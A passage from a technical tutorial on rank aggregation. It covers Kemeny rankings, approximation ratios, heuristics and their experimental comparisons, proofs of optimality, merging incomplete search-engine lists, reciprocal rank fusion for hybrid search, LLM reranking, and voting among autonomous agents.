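| Relaxation with rounding, or a random input | 4/3 | 10 |
| KwikSort, or a random input | 11/7 | 10 or 12, on average 10.8 |
| Random pivot and placement | 5/3 | 10 or 12, on average 10.95 |
| Random input alone | 2 − 2/k, here 12/7 | 10, 12 or 15, on average 12 |
| KwikSort alone | 2 | 10 or 12, on average 11.3 |
| Footrule | 2 | 10 |
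| Copeland | 4 | 10 to 15 |
| Borda | 5 | 12 or 13 |

The ratios of the randomized methods apply to their expected scores, so a single run can do worse. Running the method several times and keeping the best ranking makes this less likely. One run of KwikSort misses the score of 10 with probability 2/3, but the probability that ten runs all miss it is less than 2 percent.

A good ratio can also mean very little, because the Kemeny score includes disagreements that no ranking can avoid. McGarvey's construction is an extreme case. Almost all agents cancel out on any given pair, so with 100 alternatives even the worst ranking is within 0.05 percent of the Kemeny score.

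The excess over the fixed part is a stricter measure. On the seven-ranking profile, B C A D scores 12, which is 20 percent above the best, but it contradicts a total margin of 3, compared with 1 for A B C D. By McGarvey's construction, a fast method with a constant ratio for this excess would also approximate the smallest feedback arc set of any graph within a constant factor. The best known ratio for that problem grows roughly as log n · log log n.

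The ratio also doesn't show which alternative comes first. The rankings B C A D and A B C D have similar scores but different winners, and Borda can rank a Condorcet winner eleventh while staying within its guaranteed bound.

Splitting the list into Condorcet blocks first removes that last problem and never weakens a guarantee, since pairs from different blocks then add as few disagreements as possible. Any error then comes only from the blocks that the program cannot solve exactly. If those blocks account for a fifth of the Kemeny score, a ratio of 11/7 on them gives an overall ratio of 1 + (1/5)(4/7), or about 1.11.

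## Choosing a method and checking its output

Approximation ratios are of little help in predicting how well a method will do on ordinary profiles, so users have to choose a method based on experiments. The main experiments date from 2009 to 2015, and some of the advice drawn from them is out of date because exact solvers have become much faster. A user can also check a single output directly, and can often prove that no better ranking exists.

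### A comparison of 104 methods

In *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, Ali and Meila (2011) ran 104 methods, many of them combinations of two simpler ones, on 49 profiles and recorded each method's score and running time.

| Profiles | Agents | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| 37 web queries | 4 search engines | about 315 pages on average |
| 1 season of women's giant slalom | 16 runs | 59 skiers |
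| 8 from the Mallows model | 100 or 5,000 | 10 or 50 |
| 2 from the Plackett–Luce model | 100 | 10 or 50 |
| 1 completely random | 100 | 100 |

(The Plackett–Luce model builds a ranking from the top down, drawing each next alternative with a probability proportional to a fixed weight.)

Most of the methods were poor choices because some other method was faster and scored better. Borda was by far the fastest method with a reasonable score. Of the inexact methods, *local search* scored best. It moves single alternatives to better places until no move helps, as in step 2 of Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's scheme. On a Mallows profile with 100 agents, 50 alternatives and φ = 0.999, the integer program took about 20 seconds on eight processor cores. Local search matched or nearly matched its score in about a hundredth of the time, and Borda was about a hundred times faster than local search. On the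 web queries, local search averaged within 0.05 percent of the Kemeny score.

On the seven-ranking profile, local search reaches A B C D from any of the 24 starting orders. On larger profiles it can get stuck. Ali and Meila estimate that one run finds the optimum about half the time. If runs were independent, five would all miss it with probability 1/32. But Ali and Meila also found that the results depended much more on the profile than on the starting ranking, so on a difficult profile all five runs may well fail.

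Schalekamp and van Zuylen had already reached similar conclusions about local search, Borda and Copeland in *Rank aggregation: together we're strong* (2009), which supplied the 37 queries. The agreement is reassuring, but the two studies share the queries and the way of preparing them. Each engine returned only 100 pages, and Ali and Meila appended the other 215 or so in random order. Nearly half of the pairs in each input ranking were therefore in random order, which created some of the disagreement between the engines. The ski data instead contain artificial agreement. Skiers who missed a run were placed at the bottom in alphabetical order, so any two skiers who missed the same runs appear in the same order in all of those runs.

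### Strong, weak and no consensus

Ali and Meila's main addition to the earlier study is that the best method depends on how much the agents agree. They distinguish three regimes.

With *strong consensus*, the rankings cluster tightly around one order, as in the Mallows profiles with φ of about 0.9. Many methods find the Kemeny ranking in this case, so Ali and Meila recommend Borda.

With *weak consensus*, the agents share an order only roughly, or only near the top of the list, as in the web and ski data. A better method makes a real difference in these cases. The paper puts the possible improvement at 10 to 12 percent, but it also reports that Borda never scored more than 2.5 percent above the optimum. The two figures are hard to reconcile.

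When there is *no consensus*, the rankings are close to random or form camps with different orders, so a very low score means little. In the profile with φ = 0.999, the ranking that generated the data scored about 6 percent worse than the best ranking found, so the methods that scored better were fitting noise. If the group must decide anyway, Ali and Meila recommend a fast, simple rule such as Borda or Copeland. If the ranking is only meant to describe the agents' opinions, they recommend reporting that no single ranking describes them and looking for camps.

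Dividing Borda's score by the fixed part of the Kemeny score is a quick way to find out whether a better method is worth running. A ratio near 1 means that Borda is nearly optimal. All the synthetic profiles had ratios below 1.02, and the web queries had the highest ratios. On the seven-ranking profile, the ratio is 12/9 or 13/9, depending on how Borda breaks its tie, and a better method lowers the score from 12 or 13 to 10.

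The test can give a false alarm. In the textbook paradox, with the rankings A B C, B C A and C A B, the fixed part is 3 but every ranking scores at least 4, so the ratio is at least 4/3 even when Borda returns a Kemeny ranking.

A ratio near 1 also occurs with both strong consensus and no consensus, which call for opposite conclusions. The average minority share distinguishes the two cases. It is the fixed part divided by the product of the number of agents and the number of pairs. It is 0 when the agents are unanimous and averages 34 percent when seven agents rank at random. For the seven-ranking profile it is 9/42, or 21 percent, which suggests moderate agreement. Without D it is 7/21, or 33 percent, almost the same as for random rankings, so the agents agree about little besides D.

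| Regime | Borda's score ÷ fixed part | Minority share | Ali and Meila's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong consensus | near 1 | low | Borda |
| Weak consensus | clearly above 1 | in between | exact solution if possible, otherwise local search |
| No consensus | near 1 | about what random rankings give | a simple rule, or report that there is no consensus |

Borda's score also predicted how long the exact solution would take to compute. The integer program's running time grew roughly as the 1.46th power of the Borda ranking's average distance to the agents' rankings, so doubling that distance multiplied the running time by about 2.8. The running time did not predict how much the agents agreed.

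### What newer measurements change

Ali and Meila preferred an exact solution whenever one was available, partly because a proven optimum can't be disputed. Exact solutions are now available far more often. In Phung and Hamel's 2025 tests, a laptop solved most profiles of 100 alternatives, and many larger ones, within five minutes. For lists of that size it makes sense to try the exact method first, even when the rankings agree strongly, because Borda then saves only a little time.

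Heuristics are still useful for long lists with few agents. Phung and Hamel (2026) tested one on 100 random profiles for each number of agents, with 50 alternatives and φ = 0.9. The method splits any block of more than 20 alternatives into pieces by number of majority wins, keeping each piece to 20 or fewer where possible. It orders pieces of up to 20 exactly and larger ones at random. The table gives the average excess over the Kemeny score and, in brackets, how many of the 100 outputs were optimal.

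| Agents | Majorities only | With proven pairs | With greedy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.83% (19) | 0.97% (65) | 2.10% (42) |
| 5 | 1.58% (19) | 1.60% (21) | 1.21% (35) |
| 10 | 1.03% (24) | 0.18% (82) | 0.28% (70) |
| 15 | 0.34% (48) | 0.06% (85) | 0.05% (88) |
| 20 | 0.26% (66) | 0.01% (98) | 0.04% (90) |

"Proven pairs" are pairs whose order the reduction rules settle correctly. The greedy version also accepts borderline pairs without checking that one Kemeny ranking satisfies them all, so it can settle nearly every pair quickly and still be wrong. With four agents, it fixed 99.8 percent of all pairs, but in 58 of the 100 profiles no Kemeny ranking was consistent with the fixed pairs.

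These profiles are about as noisy as the ones that Ali and Meila classed as strong consensus, but those had at least 100 agents, enough for the noise to average out. With only five agents, the noise leaves majorities that are barely better than chance, so a profile's regime depends on its number of agents as well as its noise.

Rankings with ties need separate experiments. Brancotte, Yang and colleagues ran the first large comparison of algorithms for them in *Rank aggregation with ties* (2015), because earlier studies had used different data and measures and reached different conclusions about which algorithms work best. LISN, the French laboratory that hosts the data, lists 319 biomedical profiles, 172 from sports and web searches, and 18,800 synthetic ones. Of the synthetic profiles, 16,800 are uniformly random, so an average over the whole collection would mostly measure performance where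 no consensus exists.

Their scores are not comparable with Kemeny scores either. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* points out that they give the same penalty for reversing a pair as for tying a pair that an agent ordered, whereas Kemeny and Snell's distance gives twice the penalty for a reversal. Suppose three of seven agents put a above b, two tie them, and two put b above a. Under Kemeny and Snell's distance, a tie has a total penalty of 5 and a above b has 6, so the tie is optimal. Under the other measure, a tie has 5 and a above b has 4, so a above b is optimal.

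*Kemeny median rankings with ties* also proposes a heuristic, BOLT, which resembles Ali and Meila's recommendation. It starts from several rankings, including Borda's, Copeland's and the agents' own, and improves each by moving one alternative at a time, with ties allowed. Unlike most heuristics for this problem, it gives the same output on every run, because it makes no random choices.

All these comparisons treat a lower score as better, which can be the wrong measure if the agents are estimating a true order. *Minimising the Rank Aggregation Error* (de Weerdt, Gerding and Stein, 2016) instead examines the expected distance between the output and the correct ranking when votes are noisy and incomplete. Copeland's error was smaller than Kemeny's on Mallows profiles and real data.

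### Proving that a ranking is optimal

Checking whether a ranking is optimal is coNP-complete in general, and Madarasi shows that it remains so with three agents who split 2 to 1 on every pair. But a ranking is optimal if its score equals a lower bound on all scores, and good lower bounds are often easy to find.

For the seven-ranking profile, adding the cycle's smallest margin of 1 to the fixed part of 9 gives a lower bound of 10. The ranking A B C D reaches this bound, which anyone can verify without trusting the program that found the ranking.

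If we add up the smallest margins of several cycles, we may count the same arrow twice. We can avoid this by giving each cycle a nonnegative weight, so that the weights of the cycles through any arrow add up to no more than that arrow's margin. The sum of all the weights is then a lower bound on the total margin of the arrows that any ranking contradicts. This is because every ranking contradicts at least one arrow in each cycle. If we add up, for each contradicted arrow, the weights of the cycles through it, we count every cycle at least once, and the total is at most the contradicted margin.

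In the earlier example with six alternatives, where the relaxation had a fractional optimum, McGarvey's construction gives every arrow a margin of 2. The example has three overlapping loops of four arrows each, and no arrow is in more than two of them. Each loop can therefore have a weight of 1, because the weights on any arrow then add up to at most 2. The resulting bound is 3, which matches the relaxation's optimum of one and a half arrows with a margin of 2 each.

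A simple way to find weights is to pick any cycle, subtract its smallest margin from all its arrows, delete the arrows that reach zero, and repeat until no cycle is left. This always gives a valid bound, but not always the best one. In the six-alternative example it gives only 2, because processing the first cycle deletes arrows that the other two cycles contain.

The best possible weights come from the linear relaxation of the integer program. By linear programming duality, their sum plus the fixed part equals the relaxation's optimal value. In Ali and Meila's experiments, that value equaled the Kemeny score on all 37 web queries, so such weights can prove that each query's Kemeny ranking is optimal.

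However, the relaxation takes a lot of computation. A query with 315 pages has about 10 million loop conditions. *Implementing Recommendation Algorithms in a Large-Scale Biomedical Science Knowledge Base* (2017) reports that the number of these conditions made the relaxation prohibitively slow in practice. A common remedy is to solve without them, add only the conditions that the solution violates, and solve again, repeating until none are violated. If this stops early, the latest value is still a valid lower bound, because leaving out conditions can never raise it.

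The reduction rules give another bound. Once they have proved the order of a pair, the number of rankings that disagree with that order can replace the pair's minority count. On the seven-ranking profile, the rules put A above C. Four rankings disagree with that order, so the pair adds 4 instead of 3, which raises the bound from 9 to 10 without using cycles.

When the bound and the score differ, the error is at most the difference, as it is when a branch-and-bound search stops early. Two quicker tests can also show that a ranking is not optimal: a majority prefers the lower of two neighbours, or an exact solver can improve a short stretch. Phung and Hamel use the second test to improve a ranking. They cut it into stretches of fixed length, reorder each one optimally, then do the same with the cuts shifted by half a stretch. The running time grows in proportion to the length of the list.

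### Signs of a bad result

A reversed comparison is a simple bug to rule out first. The scores of a ranking and its reverse always add up to the number of agents times the number of pairs, which is 42 in the example. An output that scores more than half this total is worse than its own reverse.

Several rankings can be optimal, even if a solver reports only one. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra give an example with three agents, whose rankings are A B C D, C A D B and B C D A. The rankings A B C D, B C A D and C A B D all have the lowest possible score, 6, and each has a different winner. If a solver prints only one of them, the choice of winner is arbitrary. When half the agents hold one ranking and the other half hold its reverse, every ranking is optimal.

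There can therefore be several optimal rankings, and *Efficient, robust and effective rank aggregation for massive biological datasets* warns that they can be very different from each other. To check the winner, a user can rerun the solver with each other alternative fixed in first place and see whether any run reaches the same score. On the seven-ranking profile none does, since every ranking with B or C in first place scores at least 12.

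A program's output can depend on how it breaks ties. Copeland gives A, B and C two wins each on the seven-ranking profile, so a program that breaks ties alphabetically returns A B C D, the Kemeny ranking. Renaming plan A as plan Z makes the same program return B C Z D and raises the score from 10 to 12. Users can detect this kind of dependence by shuffling the order of the alternatives and running the program again, or by running a randomised method with several seeds. If the outputs differ, the user should keep the one with the lowest score and report the disagreement.

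The seven rankings have a unique Kemeny ranking, A B C D, which is proven optimal, but it does not show a real consensus because it depends heavily on who took part. Removing one of the three agents who ranked A B C D leaves every majority in the cycle at 4 to 2, so A B C D, B C A D and C A B D tie for first. Removing any of the other four agents leaves A B C D as the only Kemeny ranking.

A harsher test is the *bootstrap*, which draws a new group of seven agents at random from the original seven, allowing repeats, and recomputes the Kemeny ranking. Over all possible draws, A B C D is the only Kemeny ranking 46 percent of the time and ties with another ranking 15 percent of the time. Seven agents are too few for precise percentages, but a ranking that wins outright in less than half of the draws is not a settled consensus. D comes last in most draws. The delivery robots could therefore safely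 drop plan D, but they should treat the order of the other three as a decision they had to make, not an opinion they share.

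## Merging result lists from search engines

The methods so far assume that every agent ranks every alternative, which search engines rarely do. In 2001 Dwork and colleagues sent 37 queries to seven engines and kept the first 100 results from each. On average, a query returned about 423 different pages, of which about two appeared in all seven lists and 284, or two thirds, appeared in just one.

Most pairs of pages appear together in few lists or none. A page may be missing from a list because the engine ranked it below the cut-off or because the engine never indexed it, and the list looks the same in both cases. Some authors also build their pages to deceive ranking programs, so some of the errors in the lists are deliberate.

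### Pages that some engines leave out

A program needs a rule for pages missing from a list before it can count pairs, and the choice of rule can greatly change the result. Suppose engine 1 returns P, Q, R, and engines 2 and 3 both return Q, R, S.

| Treatment of missing pages | Kemeny ranking |
|---|---|
| Keep only the pages that every engine returned | Q R |
| Compare two pages only in lists that contain both | P Q R S |
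| Place missing pages last | Q R S P |

The merged ranking can depend on how pages missing from some lists are treated. Suppose engine 1 ranks page P above pages Q and R, while engines 2 and 3 list Q and R but not P. If missing pages don't count in comparisons, P beats both Q and R by 1 to 0 and comes first. If missing pages are placed last, engines 2 and 3 outvote engine 1 and P comes last. If only pages listed by all three engines are kept, P is dropped.

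Keeping only the shared pages is the simplest treatment, but it would have left Dwork and colleagues with about two pages per query. The choice between the other two treatments depends on why pages are missing. *Kemeny median rankings with ties under constraints on the buckets* contrasts people who rank only the films they have seen, which gives no information about their opinion of the rest, with people who name the three most trustworthy of seven news sources, which implies that they rate the other four lower. Pages can be missing from search results for either kind of reason.

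If missing pages are placed last, a program must still decide how to treat two pages that are both missing from a list. It can count them as tied or ignore that list when comparing them. If the output has no ties, both choices lead to the same ranking. If the output may contain ties, counting missing pages as tied favours outputs that tie rarely listed pages, however the other lists order them.

### Distances between incomplete lists

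The plain Kendall tau distance does not apply to two top-d lists with different pages. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, extend it by giving a penalty to each pair of pages that appear in at least one of the lists:

- If both lists contain both pages, the penalty is 1 when the orders differ and 0 otherwise.
- If one list contains both pages and the other contains only one of them, the second list implicitly ranks its page above the missing one. The penalty is 1 when this contradicts the first list.
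- If each list contains a different one of the two pages, the penalty is 1.
- If one list contains both pages and the other contains neither, the penalty is a number p between 0 and 1, which the user chooses.

The lists P Q R and Q R S are at distance 3 because they order P differently relative to each of the other three pages. With p = 0, the distance between two lists is the minimum distance between full rankings that extend them, and with p = 1/2 it is the average.

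These distances do not satisfy the triangle inequality. The list P Q is at distance 1 from P R, and P R is at distance 2 from R S, yet P Q and R S are at distance 4 + 2p. The guarantee for copying a random agent's ranking relied on that inequality, so it no longer holds as stated. However, Fagin and colleagues show that their distances stay within constant factors of a version of the footrule that does satisfy it. This version puts every missing page at one fixed place after the end of the list, such as place d + 1. The matching method minimises this footrule exactly, so the ranking it finds is also within a constant factor of the best ranking under the Kendall versions.

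They used the distance with p = 0 to compare the first 50 results of seven engines on 750 queries, on a scale from 0 for identical lists to 1. AOL Search and MSN Search were only 0.28 apart, and Lycos and AllTheWeb 0.31, while most other pairs were more than 0.78 apart. AOL and MSN both took data from the same supplier, Inktomi, and Lycos got its main results partly from AllTheWeb. Their own meta-search engine, which merged all seven lists, was 0.33 from AOL and 0.36 from MSN, but 0.73 from AltaVista and 0.82 from Northern Light. Engines with a common supplier act like several copies of one agent, which makes the merged list more similar to theirs.

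Ties need a similar decision. Sorting restaurants by star rating gives a *bucket order*, a ranking of groups whose members are tied. Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier (2011), in *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances*, study two distances between such orders. The *nearest-neighbour distance* breaks ties to bring the two orders as close together as possible. The *Hausdorff distance* breaks one order's ties to put it as far as possible from the closest version of the other, repeats this with the roles swapped, and takes the larger result. If one engine ties A, B and C and another ranks them in that order, the nearest-neighbour distance is 0 and the Hausdorff distance is 3, the largest possible for three alternatives. Kemeny and Snell's distance for this pair is halfway between perfect agreement and complete reversal.

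Both distances take only about n log n steps to compute for bucket orders. They become hard to compute when an engine leaves some pages incomparable with the rest, as it does with pages it never indexed. Suppose that an engine's list is X Y and the output is Y W X. The two lists order X and Y differently, and wherever we insert W into the engine's list, at least one more pair is ordered differently. The nearest-neighbour distance is therefore 2, and finding the best places for many such pages at once is NP-hard. Merging just two orders of this kind is also NP-hard under the nearest-neighbour distance, although two full rankings are easy to merge. Dwork and colleagues avoid the difficulty with the *induced* distance, which compares the output with each list only on the pages that the list contains. In this example, the induced distance is 1.

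### Ranking pages with a random walk

A *Markov chain* is a process that moves at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Dwork and colleagues propose four chains whose states are the pages. Each tends to move from a page to one that the engines prefer, and the share of time that it spends on each page in the long run gives the merged ranking. From a page P, the chains move as follows:

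- MC1 collects every page that some list ranks at or above P, with repetitions, and picks one at random.
- MC2 picks a random list that contains P, then a random page at or above P in that list.
- MC3 picks a random list that contains P, then any random page in it. It moves there if the list ranks that page above P, and otherwise stays.
- MC4 picks a random page from all the lists together. It moves there if most of the lists that contain both pages prefer it to P, and otherwise stays.

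The chains have two advantages over plain counting. They can connect two pages that no list compares, through other pages that the lists compare with both. They also account for the strength of the pages that a page beats, because it gains more from beating a page on which the chain spends a lot of time.

On the seven-ranking profile, MC3 moves from A to C with probability 4/28. It picks each list with probability 1/7 and C with probability 1/4, and four agents rank C above A. Working out all the moves in this way gives these long-run shares:

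| Chain | A | B | C | D | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC1 | 34% | 31% | 28% | 6% | A B C D |
| MC2 | 39% | 29% | 28% | 4% | A B C D |
| MC3 | 34.1% | 33.7% | 28.6% | 3.6% | A B C D |
| MC4 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% | A, B and C tied, then D |

MC3 generalises Borda. After one step from a random starting page, the chain is most likely to be at the alternative with the most Borda points, here B. But five of the seven agents rank A above B, so the chain often moves from B to A and in the long run spends more time at A. MC4 generalises Copeland's rule and ignores the size of the majorities. It can move only from A to C, from C to B and from B to A, each with probability 1/4, so it spends equal time at all three.

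A chain can also get stuck in a group of pages. Dwork and colleagues then rank that group first, remove it and run the chain again on the rest. In the example with P, Q, R and S, no list ranks anything above P, so all four chains end at P and return P Q R S. Chains can get stuck in the same way at any page that one engine puts first and no other engine returns.

### The argument about spam

By Dwork and colleagues' definition, a page has spammed a search engine if the engine ranks it higher than a typical user would. They assume that for any two pages, the majority of the engines that compare them agrees with the majority of human evaluators. If a page has spammed fewer than half of the engines, most engines rank every good page above it. Any method that satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion then puts all such pages below the good ones.

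Borda's method can place a spam page above a good page that most engines rank higher. Suppose one engine ranks four pages S G H I, where S is spam, and two engines rank them G H I S. Two of the three engines put every good page above S, but the Borda scores are 8 for G, 5 for H, 3 for S and 2 for I, so S finishes above I. Kemeny's rule returns G H I S.

The argument depends heavily on the phrase "engines that compare them". If S fools one engine and the other two never return it, only the fooled engine compares S with other pages. That engine alone then counts as the majority, and S comes first, like P in the earlier example. This is not rare, since two thirds of the pages in the experiment appeared in only one list. Placing missing pages last prevents this, but it also penalises good pages that only one engine has found, and finding more pages is one of the reasons for merging lists.

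### Local Kemenization

A Kemeny ranking satisfies the extended Condorcet criterion but is hard to compute. The proof that it satisfies the criterion uses only the fact that swapping two neighbours never lowers the score. Dwork and colleagues call any ranking with this weaker property *locally Kemeny optimal*. Their procedure for finding one, *local Kemenization*, starts from the output of any other method:

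1. Take the first alternative of the starting ranking.
2. Add the next alternative at the bottom.
3. While a majority prefers the new alternative to the one directly above it, swap the two.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no alternatives are left.

MacIver's *Rank aggregation basics* describes this method as an insertion sort that uses majority votes to compare items. Every swap follows a majority, so the Kemeny score can only fall.

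Borda puts B first on the seven-ranking profile and ties A and C, so a program may return either B A C D or B C A D. Starting from B A C D, the procedure places B. It adds A below B, then moves A above B because A beats B by 5 to 2. It adds C, which stays below B, and then D, which stays last. The result is A B C D, and the score falls from 13 to 10.

Local Kemenization leaves B C A D unchanged, with a score of 12. C stays below B, and A stays below C because C beats A by 4 to 3. Moving A up two places at once would lower the score to 10. A majority cycle can keep the procedure from reaching a better ranking. The local search that Ali and Meila recommend would find the better ranking here because it tries every place for an alternative. The same problem can occur with MC4's three-way tie. Of the six ways to break the tie, two lead to A B C D after local Kemenization, and the other four lead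 to B C A D or C A B D.

When the lists are short, a locally Kemeny optimal ranking can be much worse than the best one. Suppose that one list contains only X Y, another contains only Y Z, and a thousand lists contain only Z X. The ranking X Y Z is locally Kemeny optimal, since the lists prefer X to Y and Y to Z. But it contradicts a thousand lists, while Z X Y contradicts only one.

The procedure reverses a pair of pages from the starting ranking only if a majority of the lists rank them the other way, so it keeps the strengths of the first method wherever the majorities don't contradict it. Each starting ranking has only one result with these properties. The relative order of the first 100 pages does not depend on the pages after them, so a search engine can process only the top of a long list. The running time grows with the number of swaps, which is small if the starting ranking is already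 reasonable.

### What the 2001 experiments measured

Dwork and colleagues ran six methods on the 37 queries, with and without local Kemenization. One of the six was a footrule adapted to incomplete lists. Minimising the induced footrule is NP-hard, so they divided each page's place in a list by the length of that list before taking differences, which lets the problem be solved by matching again. In the table, 0 means that the output agrees with every list on every pair in that list, and 1 means that it reverses every such pair.

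| Method | Distance to the lists | After local Kemenization |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.221 | 0.214 |
| MC1 | 0.133 | 0.130 |
| MC2 | 0.131 | 0.128 |
| MC3 | 0.116 | 0.114 |
| Scaled footrule | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| MC4 | 0.105 | 0.104 |

MC4's distance from the input lists was half of Borda's, and local Kemenization lowered every score by about 1 to 3 percent. Dwork and colleagues recommend always applying local Kemenization because it takes little computation and never increases the distance.

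The table probably exaggerates Borda's weakness. It uses the induced distance, which ignores missing pages, and the chains ignore them too. Borda has to give points to missing pages, so it partly optimises something the distance doesn't measure. The table measures only agreement with the engines, so it doesn't show whether users would prefer MC4's results.

To test how the methods handle spam, Dwork and colleagues picked nine pages that they thought ranked undeservedly high in at least two search engines. A page about organic vegetables ranked first in one engine and 17th, 19th and 84th in three others. MC4 with local Kemenization moved it to 93rd. All nine pages ended between 36th and 121st under MC4, and between 23rd and 144th under the scaled footrule. The evidence is anecdotal, as Dwork and colleagues say, and they did not check how many good pages also moved down. The test also leaves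 out spam that appears in only one engine's list.

"Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web" also applies merging to queries with many words. Google at the time returned only pages that contained every word, so a search for the names of four cities in Tamil Nadu found only about 10 to 15 pages, few of them useful. The paper instead merges the results of separate searches for each pair of words. For this query, the merged list began with a site about one of the four cities.

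### Reciprocal rank fusion

Most current search software uses a simpler method. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, give a page

1/(60 + its place)

points from each list and sort by the total. *Reciprocal rank fusion* (RRF) needs no training data and no pairwise counts, and it can process one list at a time. It also ignores the engines' own relevance scores, which are often on scales that cannot be compared.

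On the seven-ranking profile, RRF gives B 0.11292 points, A 0.11269, C 0.11266 and D 0.10987. The resulting ranking, B A C D, has a Kemeny score of 13, and local Kemenization would turn it into A B C D. RRF resembles Borda on short lists because 1/61, 1/62, 1/63 and 1/64 decrease in almost equal steps. A smaller constant gives more weight to first places. With a constant of 3 or less instead of 60, RRF would return A B C D directly.

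Cormack and colleagues chose the constant 60 in a pilot experiment that merged the rankings of 30 configurations of one search system. They measured *mean average precision*, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the relevant documents come near the top. A constant of 60 scored 0.2145. Every constant they tried from 10 to 100 scored between 0.2123 and 0.2147, and 500 scored 0.2098. The best single configuration scored 0.2016, and sorting by pairwise majorities scored 0.2074. RRF then scored higher than the majority method on all four collections of rankings that research groups had submitted to TREC, a series of search evaluations. Mean average precision depends on which documents are relevant, unlike the distances in the 2001 experiments.

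They conjecture that RRF does better because one or two systems that rank a document very high can raise it a long way in the merged list, whereas under majority voting many slight preferences can outvote a few strong ones. The spam argument was about preventing one or two systems from having that much influence. The two positions are compatible if the main problem is merging results from honest systems that each find different relevant documents, but RRF is probably a poor choice where someone is trying to manipulate one of the lists.

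RRF may also be popular because it works with only two lists. Modern systems often merge just two, one from a keyword search and one from a *vector search*, which represents queries and documents as lists of numbers and looks for documents close to the query. Kemeny's rule does not settle any disagreement between two full rankings, but RRF still gives an answer.

The results of reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) depend heavily on how it scores documents missing from a list. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that finds the scientific papers behind social media posts. It merges the top 100 results from each search and gives a paper no points for a list it is missing from, as is usual. A document ranked 61st in both lists then gets 2/121 points, slightly more than the 1/61 for a document ranked first in one list and missing from the other. RRF therefore rewards agreement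 between the searches much more than a high rank in one of them.

### Keyword and vector search in 2026

Chauhan and Agarwal (2026) reviewed software documentation in September 2026 for *The Fusion Tax* and found that Elasticsearch, Azure AI Search and the LangChain framework either recommend RRF for merging the two searches or offer no other method. OpenSearch averages rescaled scores by default, and Weaviate has switched from merging ranks to merging scores.

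They also tested merging on seven collections of queries with known relevant documents. The table gives the average nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the first ten results. The last column is for merging by a weighted average of the two searches' rescaled scores, with 70 percent of the weight on the vector search.

| Collection | Keyword | Vector | RRF | Weighted scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
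| Scientific claims | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.731 |
| Financial questions | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| Nutrition | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 |
| Arguments | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.603 |
| Scientific citations | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.207 |
| COVID-19 research | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 |
| Duplicate questions | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.900 |

RRF did worse than the vector search alone on five of the seven collections. It did better only on nutrition and COVID-19, where the two searches were about equally good. This fits how RRF works, since it gives both lists the same weight even when one is much worse. Weighted scores beat the vector search on every collection, and a weight chosen on the other six collections did nearly as well.

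Averages also hide losses on many individual queries. Depending on the collection, RRF gave a worse result than the vector search on 15 to 33 percent of queries, and weighted scores gave a worse result on 8 to 21 percent. Better vector models did not remove these losses. Chauhan and Agarwal also trained a program to predict whether merging would help each query, but it never beat the fixed weight.

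Abdallah, Holdcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?*, found a similar pattern on BRIGHT, a benchmark of queries that require reasoning, where scores are low and keyword search gets 14.5 out of 100. Averaging the relevance scores from keyword search with those from SFR-Mistral, a vector search built on a language model, raised SFR-Mistral's result from 18.3 to 23.1. But averaging lowered the stronger GTE-Qwen2 from 23.3 to 21.3, and ReasonIR, a model trained for such queries, from 24.1 to 21.2. RRF followed the same trend with smaller improvements. Abdallah and colleagues recommend merging with keyword search only for models that score below about 20 on this benchmark.

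These results seem to contradict Cormack and colleagues, who found that RRF nearly always beat the best single ranking. Their pilot merged 30 rankings, so one weak ranking had little influence, whereas in a merge of two lists each has half the weight. Someone who merges two lists should therefore first measure how good each is on its own. If one is clearly better, the system should give it more weight or use it alone.

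### Rankings from language models

Many search systems have a second stage that reorders the best results with a *reranker*, a neural model that reads the query together with the candidate documents. This makes merging less important but not irrelevant. Chauhan and Agarwal reranked the first 30 candidates of each method. On the three collections where the reranker improved every method, it repaired 71 to 90 percent of the queries that merging had harmed. But other queries got worse, so the total share of harmed queries fell by a third on one collection and not at all on the other two.

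A system can also merge the outputs of several rerankers. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) uses RRF mainly for this, in a system that answers biomedical questions. All the rerankers can order the same candidates, so missing pages are rarely a problem, and a list of 20 candidates is short enough to compute an exact Kemeny ranking.

One language model can also supply all the rankings. Its ranking of the documents in a prompt may depend on the order in which they are listed. One remedy, *permutation self-consistency*, is to shuffle the list several times, ask the model for a ranking each time and merge the results.

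A simple case shows why this can work. Suppose that the correct order is A B C, and that a model always puts the document it sees first on top but otherwise ranks correctly. Showing it each document first in turn gives these answers:

| Shown first | The model's ranking |
|---|---|
| A | A B C |
| B | B A C |
| C | C A B |

Two of the three answers are wrong, but majorities of 2 to 1 rank A above B, A above C and B above C, so the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C. With more documents the majorities grow, because each document comes first in a smaller share of the runs.

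Shuffling removes only the errors that depend on the order of the documents. If the model ranks long documents too high, it does so in every run, so the rankings appear to agree strongly and the merged ranking repeats the mistake. Each additional ranking also requires another run of the model.

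## Combining rankings reported by autonomous agents

A delivery robot has to carry out the plan that comes first, whereas a search engine has no stake in the merged list. If several companies own the seven robots, a company may program its robot to report whichever ranking gets the company a better plan. Robots also break down, and some fleets have no central computer to collect the rankings.

### Voting instead of negotiating

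Agents in early multi-agent systems research usually negotiated over joint plans. In *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents*, Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) proposed voting instead. They argued that negotiation mainly serves to reveal each agent's preferences, since a program that knows them can compute the best joint choice. A vote can replace negotiation if the agents report their preferences truthfully.

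To make truthful reports worthwhile, they used a scheme that the economist Edward Clarke published in 1971. Each agent reports how much every alternative is worth to it, in a common unit, and the alternative with the highest total wins. An agent whose report changes the winner pays a tax equal to the difference between the other agents' total for the alternative that would otherwise have won and their total for the actual winner.

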